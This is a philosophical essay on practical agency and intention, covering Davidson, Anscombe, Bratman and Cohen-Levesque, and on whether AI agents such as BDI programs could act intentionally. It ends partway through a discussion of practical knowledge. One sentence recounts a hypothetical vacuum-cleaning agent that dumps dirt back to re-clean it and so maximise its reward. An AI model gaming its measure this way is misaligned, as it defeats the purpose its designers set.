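# Competent Practical Agency and Whether Artificial Systems Could Have It

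## Doing, happening and the powers of an agent

Practical agency is the capacity to act, which involves adopting a goal, working out how to reach it and carrying out the plan. Philosophers have written about it since Plato and Aristotle, nearly always with adult human beings in mind. Computer scientists also use the word "agent" for programs and robots. The newest of these are AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Whether such a system is an agent in the philosophers' sense depends on what acting requires. Philosophers usually approach that question through the everyday contrast between what someone does and what happens to them.

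### Action and happening

Someone who raises an arm to greet a friend does something, while a sleeper whose arm goes up because somebody tickles him does not, although the arm may travel the same path. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of raising an arm once we subtract the arm's going up. On a common reading, found for example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the answer would be whatever the tickled sleeper's movement lacks. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) adds that a magnetic pulse to the brain can make a hand rise, and a tap below the knee can make a leg kick, without the person doing anything. The same contrast exists in thought, between reasoning one's way to a solution and having it turn up while the mind wanders.

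An action is something an agent does, not something that merely happens to it or in it. Movement doesn't distinguish the two, because an agent can exercise its agency by not doing something. A lecturer who misses her class because her alarm is broken doesn't miss it on purpose, but a colleague who stays away to protest pay cuts is exercising his agency. Maria Alvarez concludes from cases like the second that the power to act is a two-way power, which an agent can either exercise or refrain from exercising in the same circumstances.

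A single action can also have several descriptions. In Donald Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson counted this as one action, though Alvin Goldman and others count several. On Davidson's view, the man acts intentionally under the description "turning on the light" and unintentionally under the description "alerting the burglar". The usual qualification is therefore that an intentional action is one done on purpose under some description that the agent has in mind.

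For early modern writers such as Descartes and Hobbes, the sleeper lacks a desire or an act of will that causes the movement. Many present-day philosophers say the missing element is an intention, the state of being settled on doing something.

### From acid to ants to people

In the widest sense, acid is active when it eats into metal and fire is active when it burns a log, while the metal and the log are passive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", and Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* calls it a fallacy to suppose that only human beings are ever active and everything else is always passive. Philosophers deliberately use "action" in a much narrower sense. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which fire does not. The things people do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting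 a sweater, form a still narrower class, which a long tradition treats as exercises of reason.

Philosophers disagree about whether animals are agents. Davidson argued that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, that this requires beliefs, and that only a creature with the concept of belief can have any. He thought animals lacked that concept, so he denied that they act intentionally. Because he defined every action as intentional under some description, he seems committed to saying that animals never act at all. Helen Steward replies that children appear to recognise agents before they ascribe beliefs to anyone, which suggests that the ordinary idea of an agent requires less than Davidson thought. His conclusion is also hard to accept because it would class hunting cats and human infants with fire, as things that do not act.

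### What computer scientists mean by an agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the best-known textbook of artificial intelligence. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents* they define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. The agent's behaviour is then a function

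f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions open to the agent. For every history of percepts, the function gives an action.

Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table of this policy for every history of up to ten percepts would have 1,398,100 rows (4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰), but a program for it takes only a few lines. Russell and Norvig distinguish the function, which the table lists, from the program. The function describes the machine from outside, and many different programs could produce it.

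A thermostat meets this definition. Its sensor registers the temperature, its switch controls the heater, and its function is to turn the heater on below the set point and off above it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth call the thermostat an agent in the section *Agents Situated in Environments* of their AI textbook, adding only that it arguably does not know what its preferences are. Their chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* gives a worm, a lamp and a corporation as further examples.

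Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to define agents more strictly. They pointed out that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent. They instead define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and its output does not normally change its next input. A thermostat still qualifies, as Franklin and Graesser admit.

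None of this is a problem for engineers. Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of sorting the world into agents and everything else. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but would learn little by doing so. They also leave the designer to set the standard of success, and warn that if the vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, its best policy may be to clean the floor, dump the dirt back and clean again. An engineer would see this as a badly chosen measure, but a philosopher would also ask whether picking up dirt was ever the machine's own end.

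In philosophy an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and "act" usually has the narrow sense, in which acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. When a thermostat turns on the heater, its mechanism causes this and its designer had a purpose, but there seems to be no reason for which the thermostat itself did anything. It is an agent by the textbook definition but not by the philosophical one. Wong complains that AI researchers treat artificial systems as agents on an "entirely undefended premise". The complaint does little damage to the textbook definition as a modelling tool, but it is fair against anyone who infers from that definition that an AI system does things in the way that people or cats do.

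### Three questions about any candidate

Wong separates two questions that philosophers of action have tended to conflate: whether a piece of behaviour is an action or a mere happening, and whether the system that produced it is an agent at all. Nobody bothers to ask the second question about healthy adults, but it has to come first for a machine, because a system that cannot act has no actions to distinguish from mere happenings.

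For an artificial system it helps to divide the matter a little further:

1. Is it an agent at all?
2. Is it an agent that acts intentionally?
3. Is it competent at acting?

A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues ascribe a "minimal" agency to bacteria, which keep themselves going by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings, without any mental picture of a goal. The sphex wasp is more complicated but still a doubtful case. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, comes out and pulls the caterpillar inside. Russell and Norvig report that if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and continues with the same plan, even after dozens of interventions.

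O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, uses this kind of rigidity to argue for conditions on acting intentionally. She argues that an agent must respond flexibly to obstacles, and must have what this seems to require, namely information that it revises rationally and desires or something like them. It must also have some independence from the desires given to it by biology or a designer. Her imagined cat, which stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches, plausibly meets these conditions without deliberating.

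O'Brien then imagines a computer with a built-in, desire-like state. In certain circumstances there is an 80% chance that the computer suppresses this state and a 20% chance that the state guides its behaviour. The designer has not fixed what will happen, so the machine has some independence. Yet O'Brien finds it unclear whether the computer itself controls anything. Her hesitation seems right, because a random step between programme and output reduces the designer's control without giving control to the machine.

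The third question is independent of the other two. A beginner who sets out to make hollandaise and curdles it has acted intentionally but badly. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees more steadily than most people could with a coal fire, and nobody takes that as proof of agency. A high success rate on some task is therefore at most part of an answer to the third question.

### Practical powers and competence

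A practical power is a capacity used in acting, such as adopting an end, choosing means, carrying out a plan or correcting course. Not every disposition is a practical power. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, from the abilities of agents. A glass shatters when a stone hits it, but it does not use its fragility to do anything.

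The literature has no agreed definition of "competent practical agent". The working definition here is an agent that has the full set of practical powers and succeeds by using them, not by luck.

That definition does not specify which powers make up the full set, or whether they always occur together. John Hyman argues in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015) that human agency has four dimensions (psychological, ethical, intellectual and physical) and that none of them reduces to another. If he is right, it would be unwise to infer that a system strong in one dimension is strong in the others.

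The clause about luck goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished making from acting proper. Making succeeds when its product turns out right, which can happen by chance because the product is separate from the making. Acting justly has no separate product, and Aristotle thought nobody does it by luck. Much of the work people give AI agents, such as writing software or booking travel, is making in this sense, so the finished product alone is weak evidence of the agent's powers.

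### A dinner for eight

Suppose someone gives the same task to a cook, who has a kitchen, and to an AI agent, which has an email account, a web browser and a payment card. The task is to arrange a dinner for eight people on Saturday at seven, including one guest who is allergic to nuts. Russell and Norvig describe a software agent as receiving inputs such as keystrokes, files and network packets, and acting by displaying text, writing files and sending packets. The AI agent therefore cannot cook the dinner itself and has to get someone else to do it.

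| Step | The cook | The AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take on the end | Agrees to give the dinner | Accepts the request as its task |
| Find out what matters | Asks about budget and diets | Emails the guests and reads their replies |
| Choose the means | Picks a nut-free menu that one oven can manage | Compares caterers and picks one that can keep nuts out |
| Put the steps in order | Shops on Friday, starts the stew at noon, leaves the fish till last | Confirms the number of guests before paying a deposit |
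| Carry out the plan | Shops, cooks, lays the table | Books, pays, sends the address and the time |
| Keep track | Knows that the stew is on and the salad still to do | Records which bookings are firm and which are pending |
| Correct course | Finds no cod at the market and buys mussels | Receives a cancellation and finds another caterer |
| Finish | Serves the food and turns off the oven | Checks that the food has arrived and orders nothing more |

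The right-hand column uses the verbs any user would choose. The dispute is over whether "accepts" and "keeps track" mean the same thing there as they do for the cook.

Suppose also that nobody falls ill from either dinner. If the cook forgot about the allergy and left out the walnut tart only because the shop had sold out of walnuts, the guest was safe by luck. The same is true if an AI agent lost the guest's email and happened to book a caterer who never uses nuts. Both dinners would look the same as competently arranged ones. To find the difference, one would have to change the circumstances, for example by making walnuts available, and see what the cook or AI agent then does.

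### Living bodies and working parts

Some philosophers think the AI agent cannot have practical agency because, unlike the cook, it has no living body. The mildest version of this organism requirement calls only for an organism of some kind, which could be a bacterium. A stricter version requires an animal, and the strictest requires a human-like animal. Functionalists about agency hold instead that a system is an agent because of how its states work together, whatever they are made of. This view fits well with the most widely held theory of action, on which a being can act intentionally if it has beliefs, desires and intentions that would cause the right movements in the right way. A functionalist can accept this theory and still deny that any machine yet built has such states.

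## Intention: being settled on what to do

A cook who intends on Monday to give a dinner on Saturday has an intention for the future. When she chops onions on Saturday to make a stew, making the stew is the intention with which she acts, and her chopping is an intentional action. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) began much of the modern discussion, found it implausible that the word simply has three meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory is to explain how the three uses are related. Anscombe and Donald Davidson both started from what a person is doing now, while Michael Bratman started from plans for later. Programmers adopted Bratman's account.

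### Davidson: reasons that are also causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson explained an intentional action by its "primary reason", a desire for some end paired with a belief that the action will serve it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. The pair rationalises the trip by showing what Larry saw in going. Davidson also claimed, more controversially, that the pair causes the action.

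Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied this. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. He thought a driver's desire to signal a turn was not independent of her signalling intentionally, because without the desire it would not count as intentional signalling. Davidson replied that Melden had confused events with descriptions of them. We call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it, but the sun's shining and the burn are still separate events.

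Davidson also had a positive argument. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he went for the haircut. Davidson held that we can explain this difference only by saying that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, made him go and the desire for soda did not.

Some opponents answer with counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Larry went for the haircut if he would have gone even with no soda on sale, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair. On their view, these facts reflect Larry's purpose and need no causal explanation. A causal theorist will ask what makes the counterfactuals true, and "his purpose" explains little unless Larry's purpose helps cause what he does. Both sides, though, recommend the same test to anyone judging a cook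 or a machine from outside, which is to remove one of the possible reasons and see whether the behaviour changes.

Davidson's 1963 theory did not treat intention as a separate state. On that theory, stating the intention with which Larry went only redescribes his going in terms of his reason. Davidson later saw that this leaves out "pure intending". Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, and then there is no action to redescribe. If the intention exists before the action, there is no reason to deny that it also exists during the action.

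By 1978 Davidson treated an intention as an "all-out" judgement that the action is desirable. A cook who thinks that stew would be good because it is cheap has made only a conditional judgement, and might still decide against stew. When she concludes without qualification that making stew is the thing to do, she intends to make it. Davidson added that nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible.

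Bratman found a problem with treating intention as an all-out judgement. Suppose a cook is deciding between two equally good menus and has time for only one. If an all-out judgement ranks its object above every alternative, she cannot choose either menu, although people settle such ties every day. If it ranks its object only as no worse than the alternatives, she can intend to make both menus while knowing that she doesn't have time.

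Weakness of will raises a related problem. A smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to go on smoking. Davidson argued that the smoker's conclusion is conditional on the considerations he has taken into account, while his unconditional judgement favours smoking. Few philosophers have accepted this, because it seems possible to judge unconditionally that quitting is better and smoke anyway. Both problems suggest that settling on an action involves more than rating it highly.

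### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" is a request for the agent's reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, so idle doodling can be intentional. Someone who answers "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question, which shows that they were not doing it intentionally.

Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arms up and down at a pump. We can ask why he is doing this, and ask "Why?" again after each answer. He is moving his arms to operate the pump, and he is operating the pump to send water into a house. The water is poisoned, and he is pumping it to poison the people who live there. He wants to kill them and so bring about world peace. If he is also waking a neighbour's dog without knowing it, he is not waking the dog intentionally.

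Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and each description names a means to what the next one names. The series therefore runs from means to end:

moving his arms → operating the pump → pumping water → poisoning the household → killing them, for the sake of peace

Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that this is the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons about what to do. The man would start with peace, decide that it requires these deaths, choose to cause them with poison, choose to deliver the poison through the water supply, and finally arrive at the pump handle. Anscombe's point is that the action has this order because it is the order in which he understands what he is doing, even if he did not go through the steps in his head that morning. How he knows what he is doing is a separate and much disputed question.

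The account handles actions in progress well, and it explains why an intentional action has several descriptions but not just any description. It handles Larry's case less well. He could answer "to get a haircut" or "to buy a soda" in good faith, and his readiness to give one of these answers does not prove that it was his reason. The problem is worse for a chatbot, which can produce a plausible series of answers for almost any behaviour. Those answers give its actual reasons only if they correspond to an order of means and ends that shaped the behaviour as it happened.

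Future intention is the other hard case. Anscombe saw no sharp break between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A", and Michael Thompson and others have developed this into the view that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. Ordinary speech gives this view some support, since one can say on Monday "I am visiting the zoo on Thursday". If they are right, intending is not a separate mental state that we could look for. The view fits a long project such as the dinner, where it is hard to say exactly when preparing stops and doing begins.

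The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several cases that fit it badly:

- Someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation at all.
- Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route, and has already taken a wrong turn, is not on the way to doing that.
- Someone may intend to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert, but not both, and it is hard to name the action now under way.

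*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both the view that intention is a plan-like state and Thompson's alternative. It holds that someone who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or performing some failed version of doing it, and that the two cases share no inner state of intention. That would also explain the wrong turn, as a failed case of walking home by the shortest route. But someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has neither succeeded nor failed yet, and a state of the person seems the natural way to account for that intention.

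### Bratman: intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's theory, set out most fully in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. Deliberation has no natural stopping point, so a creature that reopened every question whenever it could would get little done. Forming an intention closes a question. It also lets people decide before they are tired or tempted, carry out projects that take weeks, and coordinate with others who need to know what they will do. Such plans are usually partial. Someone who has settled on a beach holiday in Daytona still has to decide where to stay and for how long. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman says that prior plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action.

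The dinner for eight shows how these roles work. The cook has planned a beef stew and a fish course, and one guest cannot eat nuts. On Friday evening another guest writes that she is vegetarian.

First, an intention controls conduct. The cook would also like to spend Saturday in bed, but this desire, even if it is strong, is only one thing to weigh against others. By contrast, her intention to give the dinner will lead her to start cooking when the time comes, unless she changes her mind.

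An intention also resists reconsideration. After reading the message, she still treats it as settled that she will give a dinner and that it will be on Saturday, and she thinks only about the food. This resistance has limits. If four guests had written to say they had flu, she would have had good reason to reconsider whether to give the dinner that Saturday.

The intention then raises a question about means. Because she intends to feed all eight people, she now has to work out what the vegetarian will eat. A neighbour who reads the same message over her shoulder learns the same fact but doesn't have to solve this problem, because the neighbour has no such intention.

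Finally, her existing intentions rule out some of the answers. A nut roast is the obvious vegetarian dish, but she already intends to keep nuts out of the meal. A vegetable gratin would need the oven while the fish is in it. She does not have to weigh the merits of either dish, because neither fits the plan. She settles on a lentil curry, which she can cook on the hob.

Two norms go with these roles:

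- **Consistency.** It is irrational to intend A, intend B, and believe that one cannot do both.
- **Means-end coherence.** It is irrational to intend an end E, believe that achieving E requires intending M, and not intend M.

The cook breaks the norm of consistency if she still intends to feed everybody, intends to serve only beef and fish, and believes that the vegetarian will eat neither. She breaks the norm of means-end coherence if she intends to make the curry, believes that she must therefore plan to buy lentils before the shop closes, and does not intend to buy any. She could satisfy this second norm equally well by giving up the curry, so it does not follow that she ought to buy lentils. Bratman came to accept this reading, on which the norms forbid certain combinations of attitudes but do not require any particular attitude.

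Philosophers disagree about why anyone should obey these norms. Bratman avoided saying that an intention gives a person a new reason to act, because then a foolish act could become less foolish merely because someone had decided on it. He argued at first that people who keep their plans consistent and coherent get more of what they want in the long run. Critics replied that a habit can be useful in general and still lead to a stupid choice in a particular case. Bratman later added that coherence is part of governing oneself, which is valuable in itself. Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and others think that there are no special norms for intentions, only reasons for and against actions. On their view, the cook who forgets the lentils has failed her guest but broken no further rule. Even if they are right, the roles are still a good description of what intentions do, and the intentions of a planner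 that ignored consistency and coherence would soon be unable to play them.

### Two targets, one intention?

The Simple View holds that whoever does A intentionally intends to do A. Bratman gave the view this name in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) and argued that it is false. According to *Contrastive Intentions*, the view is appealing because the things we do intentionally seem to be the things we choose to do, and choosing to do something seems to involve forming an intention to do it.

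In Bratman's counterexample, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game, he tries to hit a target with a missile. The games are linked so that hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both targets at once, both games shut down and neither target counts as hit. The player knows all this. Since each target is hard to hit, he sensibly shoots at both, and he hits the first one in just the way he was trying to.

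The player hit the first target intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was going about the second target in exactly the same way, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knew that he could not hit both, so his intentions were inconsistent with his beliefs, and by the norm of consistency he was irrational. Yet his strategy was not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player did not intend to hit either target in particular, but intended to try for each and hit one intentionally in carrying out that intention. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, describes this as the distinction between acts that an agent intends and acts that the agent does in the course of fulfilling an intention.

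Hugh McCann objected that this adds a needless state. Besides intending to hit the target, there is now "endeavouring" to hit it, which guides the player's hand in much the same way. One can avoid the extra state by keeping the Simple View and relaxing the norm of consistency, so that it is sometimes sensible to have inconsistent intentions. Others, including Richard Holton, suggest that intentions can be partial, as beliefs can. Bratman's case leaves these options open, but it shows that the Simple View and a strict norm of consistency cannot both be true, so a test for machines cannot consistently assume both.

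Side effects provide a separate argument against the Simple View. Suppose the man at the pump is only a hired hand, who discovers that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping for his wage. On Bratman's view, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to poison anyone. He does still intend to pump the water. Both cases are therefore consistent with a weaker principle, that whoever does something intentionally is carrying out some intention, though perhaps not an intention to do that thing.

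Even the weaker principle is awkward for a theory of intentions as plans, because people wave to a friend or catch a falling spoon without having planned it. John Searle dealt with such cases by distinguishing prior intentions from "intentions in action", which begin with the action. That saves the principle, but it means accepting that some intentions involve little planning.

### Commitment in symbols

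Programmers who wanted to build planning agents needed something more exact. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined intention in terms of belief, goals and time. Their central notion is the persistent goal:

(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

Here x is an agent and p a state of affairs. BEL stands for belief, LATER p means that p is false now and true at some later time, and □ means "always". BEFORE takes two statements and means that if the second ever comes true, the first comes true before it. In words, x has a persistent goal that p when x has the goal that p be true later, believes that p is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before coming to believe that p is true or that it never will be.

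An agent then intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes cases where someone does what they meant to do without realising it.

The definition handles side effects rather neatly. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals are whatever is true in every future it has chosen, and it can choose only futures it believes possible. If the cook thinks a sink full of dirty dishes is inevitable, it is therefore one of her goals. If a guest then offers to bring paper plates, she is no longer sure about the dishes, and they stop being a goal. The goal was not persistent, because she dropped it without believing either that the dishes were dirty or that they never would be. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, report that some of the side-effect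 problem remains, and that agents in the theory still believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which real people do not.

Creel and colleagues also take up three objections by Munindar Singh. First, Cohen and Levesque had proved that a persistent goal will eventually come true under certain conditions, but those conditions do not require the agent to act on it. Second, the theory does not allow an agent to intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just knocked on a door believes that she has just knocked, so "to have just knocked" cannot be one of her persistent goals. Third, the theory requires an agent with two projects to know in advance how their steps will fit together. The cook would need to know on Friday when she would leave the curry to stir the stew. Creel and colleagues repair the theory by assuming that agents do not put things off forever, by attaching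 an expected outcome to each action, and by allowing intentions for the future that do not yet include a full plan. A lumberjack can then intend a second stroke of the axe, because he expects it to cut deeper than the first.

The formula also omits means and reasoning about means, and the only reasons it gives for dropping a goal are success and impossibility. If the guests all ask to call off the dinner, a cook who fits the formula will go on cooking. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow goals that depend on a background condition, such as the guests still wanting to come.

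The formula also differs from Bratman's account, in which an intention is disposed to resist reconsideration under pressure. The formula depends only on what actually happens, so a cook who would have given up at the first discouraging word, but never heard one, satisfies it as well as a determined cook does.

### From plans to software

Bratman's account of how limited people avoid endless deliberation was also useful for designing limited machines. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a logic that treats beliefs, desires and intentions as three separate basic notions, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of the other two. Programs organized around these three notions are called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, systems. An early one was Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System. According to Creel's thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005),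 it was first used to detect faults on the NASA Space Shuttle.

Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016), in course notes on such systems, divide the systems' reasoning into two stages. Deliberation selects a state of affairs to bring about, which becomes an intention, and means-ends reasoning then produces a plan for achieving it. The program carries out the plan, checks the result, and tends to try again if the attempt failed. It does not adopt new intentions that conflict with its current ones. If an AI agent of this kind were arranging the catered version of the dinner, it would keep "feed eight people on Saturday" as an intention. When the vegetarian's email arrived, it would look for a new caterer or a new dish without reconsidering whether to hold the dinner.

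The label on a BDI program's list of "intentions" doesn't show that the program has intentions. If a programmer renamed the field "field 17" throughout, the program would run exactly as before. A personnel database might have a column called "intention" that records when employees mean to retire, but those intentions belong to the employees. A system with no such field might still have some internal state that guides its behaviour, survives distractions and excludes conflicting options. Experiments are needed to determine whether current AI models have states like that.

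Some founders of the field claimed no more than this. Creel describes Cohen and Levesque's theory as a specification for designing artificial agents, which therefore need not be true of human minds, though Cohen and Levesque thought that their principles also approximate a theory of human action. Creel also quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who thought it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when this conveys the same information about the machine as it does about a person. This condition is sensible and demanding. Saying that a person intends to cook for eight implies that she will look for another shop if the first one is shut, and will not casually accept an invitation for the same evening. If a program's "intention" supports only a few such predictions, the word conveys much less about the program than it does about a person.

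### What an intention needs from its owner

Davidson thought that only a creature with language can have beliefs, desires and intentions. Many philosophers find this too strict, because the best explanation of what some animals do seems to involve what they want and believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive, a simpler mechanism that does not represent any goal, can sometimes replace a desire in such explanations. So a cat's persistence at a mousehole does not establish that it has a plan. Davidson's requirement may now be easier for machines to meet than for cats, because language models produce fluent sentences, although it is a further question whether they mean anything by them.

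The case that intention requires a concept of oneself starts from the fact that people intend to *do* things. "I intend to go home" is about what the speaker will do, and "I intend that I will have got home" sounds odd because it suggests that she doesn't mind how she gets there. An intention must therefore connect with its owner's own conduct. But that connection can be purely practical, since a state can move a cat's legs and no one else's even if the cat has no thought of itself. Planning requires more, because a planner has to distinguish the steps it will take from those it leaves to others. An AI agent arranging the dinner has to keep track that it pays the deposit and the caterer cooks. This looks like a modest kind of self-representation, well short of a conception of oneself as a person with a past and a future. Anscombe's account is stricter, because her question applies only to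 an agent that recognises itself as acting under the relevant description.

On the functionalist view, the right roles are enough, and language and a concept of oneself matter only as ways of filling them. This is persuasive as far as planning goes, because Bratman identified intentions by their roles, but it leaves open how much a state must do to fill them. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to ascribe such states to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Most defenders of the causal theory also require the system to have inner states that really represent its ends and means, and to be able to use them as premises in reasoning. A field in a BDI program affects what the program does, but whether it represents a dinner, or the programmer merely interprets it that way, depends on a theory of representation that philosophers do not yet agree on.

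A BDI program may have a filter that stops it from adopting two intentions it classes as incompatible. People have no such filter, so the cook can accept an invitation for Saturday evening, remember the dinner an hour later, and ring back to apologise. Her intentions are subject to the norm of consistency partly because she can break it and then put matters right. A program that can never hold conflicting intentions is more consistent than she is, but that alone doesn't show it can notice a conflict and resolve it. A program comes closer to doing what she does if it books the caterer, discovers that the vegetarian will have nothing to eat, and changes the order.

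## Practical knowledge: knowing what one is doing

The man at the pump doesn't need to watch his arms before he can say that he is pumping water, but a passer-by does. Anscombe held that everyone who acts intentionally knows what they are doing in this way, "without observation". She called this practical knowledge and contrasted it with speculative knowledge, her term for ordinary knowledge of facts, such as the passer-by's knowledge that somebody is pumping.

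The idea of knowledge without observation came from Wittgenstein, who applied it to the position of one's own limbs. Most people can tell with their eyes shut whether a knee is bent. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* describes how Anscombe extended the idea to intention. But Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, argues that limbs are a poor model for action, because a knee can be bent whether or not its owner is aware of it. By contrast, a bell-ringer who exclaims "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it!" was not ringing the bell intentionally.

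Anscombe also thought that this knowledge extends beyond the agent's body. In her example, she crosses the room, someone asks what the noise is, and she answers "Opening the window". She counted this as knowledge of what is happening to the window. She rejected as "a mad account" the more cautious view that she would know only her intention, or at most her bodily movement, and would find out about the window by looking. She argued that people often know the distant result they are producing better than the movements that produce it. Someone raising an arm knows that she is raising it, but not which muscles are contracting.

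### The shopper's list and the detective's list

A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective's record is wrong, and he corrects it by crossing out "butter". The shopper's list is fine, so he has to go back for the butter rather than change the list. Anscombe described the shopper's error with a remark borrowed from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, that the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. Philosophers now say that the two lists have different directions of fit.

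Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* applies the contrast to a woman who thinks she is drinking her own coffee but has someone else's cup. On learning this, she puts the cup down and picks up her own, rather than just changing her mind about whose coffee it is. If she had thought that pangolins were thriving and learned that they are endangered, she would have needed to correct only her opinion.

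Anscombe also took from Thomas Aquinas the phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge is "derived from the objects known". Most sympathetic readers think she meant a formal cause, Aristotle's name for what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than a thought that gives the body a push. Schwenkler, in *Understanding ‘Practical Knowledge’*, imagines Vashti cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. A film of the scene would show a hand, an egg and a bowl. As with the man at the pump, her own understanding of means and ends unites them in a single project.

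Schwenkler thinks this is right but incomplete, because it does not explain how Vashti's understanding affects what her hand and the egg do. He adds that she uses this understanding to keep what she does in line with what she means to do. The addition seems necessary, because if her understanding never led her to fish a piece of shell out of the bowl, it would only describe her cooking.

The claim about observation is harder to defend. Windows stick and chalk breaks, so it is hard to see how anyone could know without looking that a window is opening or that words are appearing on a board. Hanna Pickard proposes that agents know what they are doing through body sense, the feeling of one's own limbs from the inside. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, replies that such feedback takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what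 to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she lifts the chalk. This is a good objection to the idea that body sense fully explains such knowledge, but it doesn't show that the teacher knows, without looking, that the words are appearing.

Schwenkler accordingly gives up the strict claim. Aquinas modelled practical knowledge on God's knowledge of creation, and God needs no materials. Human beings work on things that already exist, so they can be wrong about what they are doing and may need to look in order to know. Schwenkler holds that their knowledge is still practical if it helps to bring about what it represents. Campbell stays closer to Anscombe, holding that looking at the cup helps the woman bring her drinking into line with her judgement but is not her evidence for that judgement.

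### Testing the principle

Anscombe's thesis implies a knowledge condition on intentional action: if S is intentionally doing A, S knows that S is doing A. Philosophers usually add "under some description", and this can mean two things.

- Same description: if S is intentionally doing A, S knows that she is doing A, under that very description.
- Some description: if S is intentionally doing A, there is at least one description of her action under which she knows that she is doing it.

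Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets. He presses hard, intending to make ten legible copies, but he doesn't know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. If Davidson is right, the same-description principle is false, and so is a weaker principle that requires only confident belief. The some-description principle is consistent with the example, because the man knows that he is writing, and Davidson accepted a principle of this kind.

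Anscombe's defenders deny that the man makes the copies intentionally. Michael Thompson stresses that practical knowledge is about what is in progress, so someone can know that she is making ten copies even if a bomb goes off and she never finishes. In ordinary life, a man who wanted ten copies would check the bottom sheet, go over the faint ones again, and know throughout what he was doing. Davidson's man apparently has one attempt and no chance to check, which Thompson compares to buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile, who could succeed only by luck. These replies have some force, since Davidson doesn't say how well the man controls the pressure of his pen.

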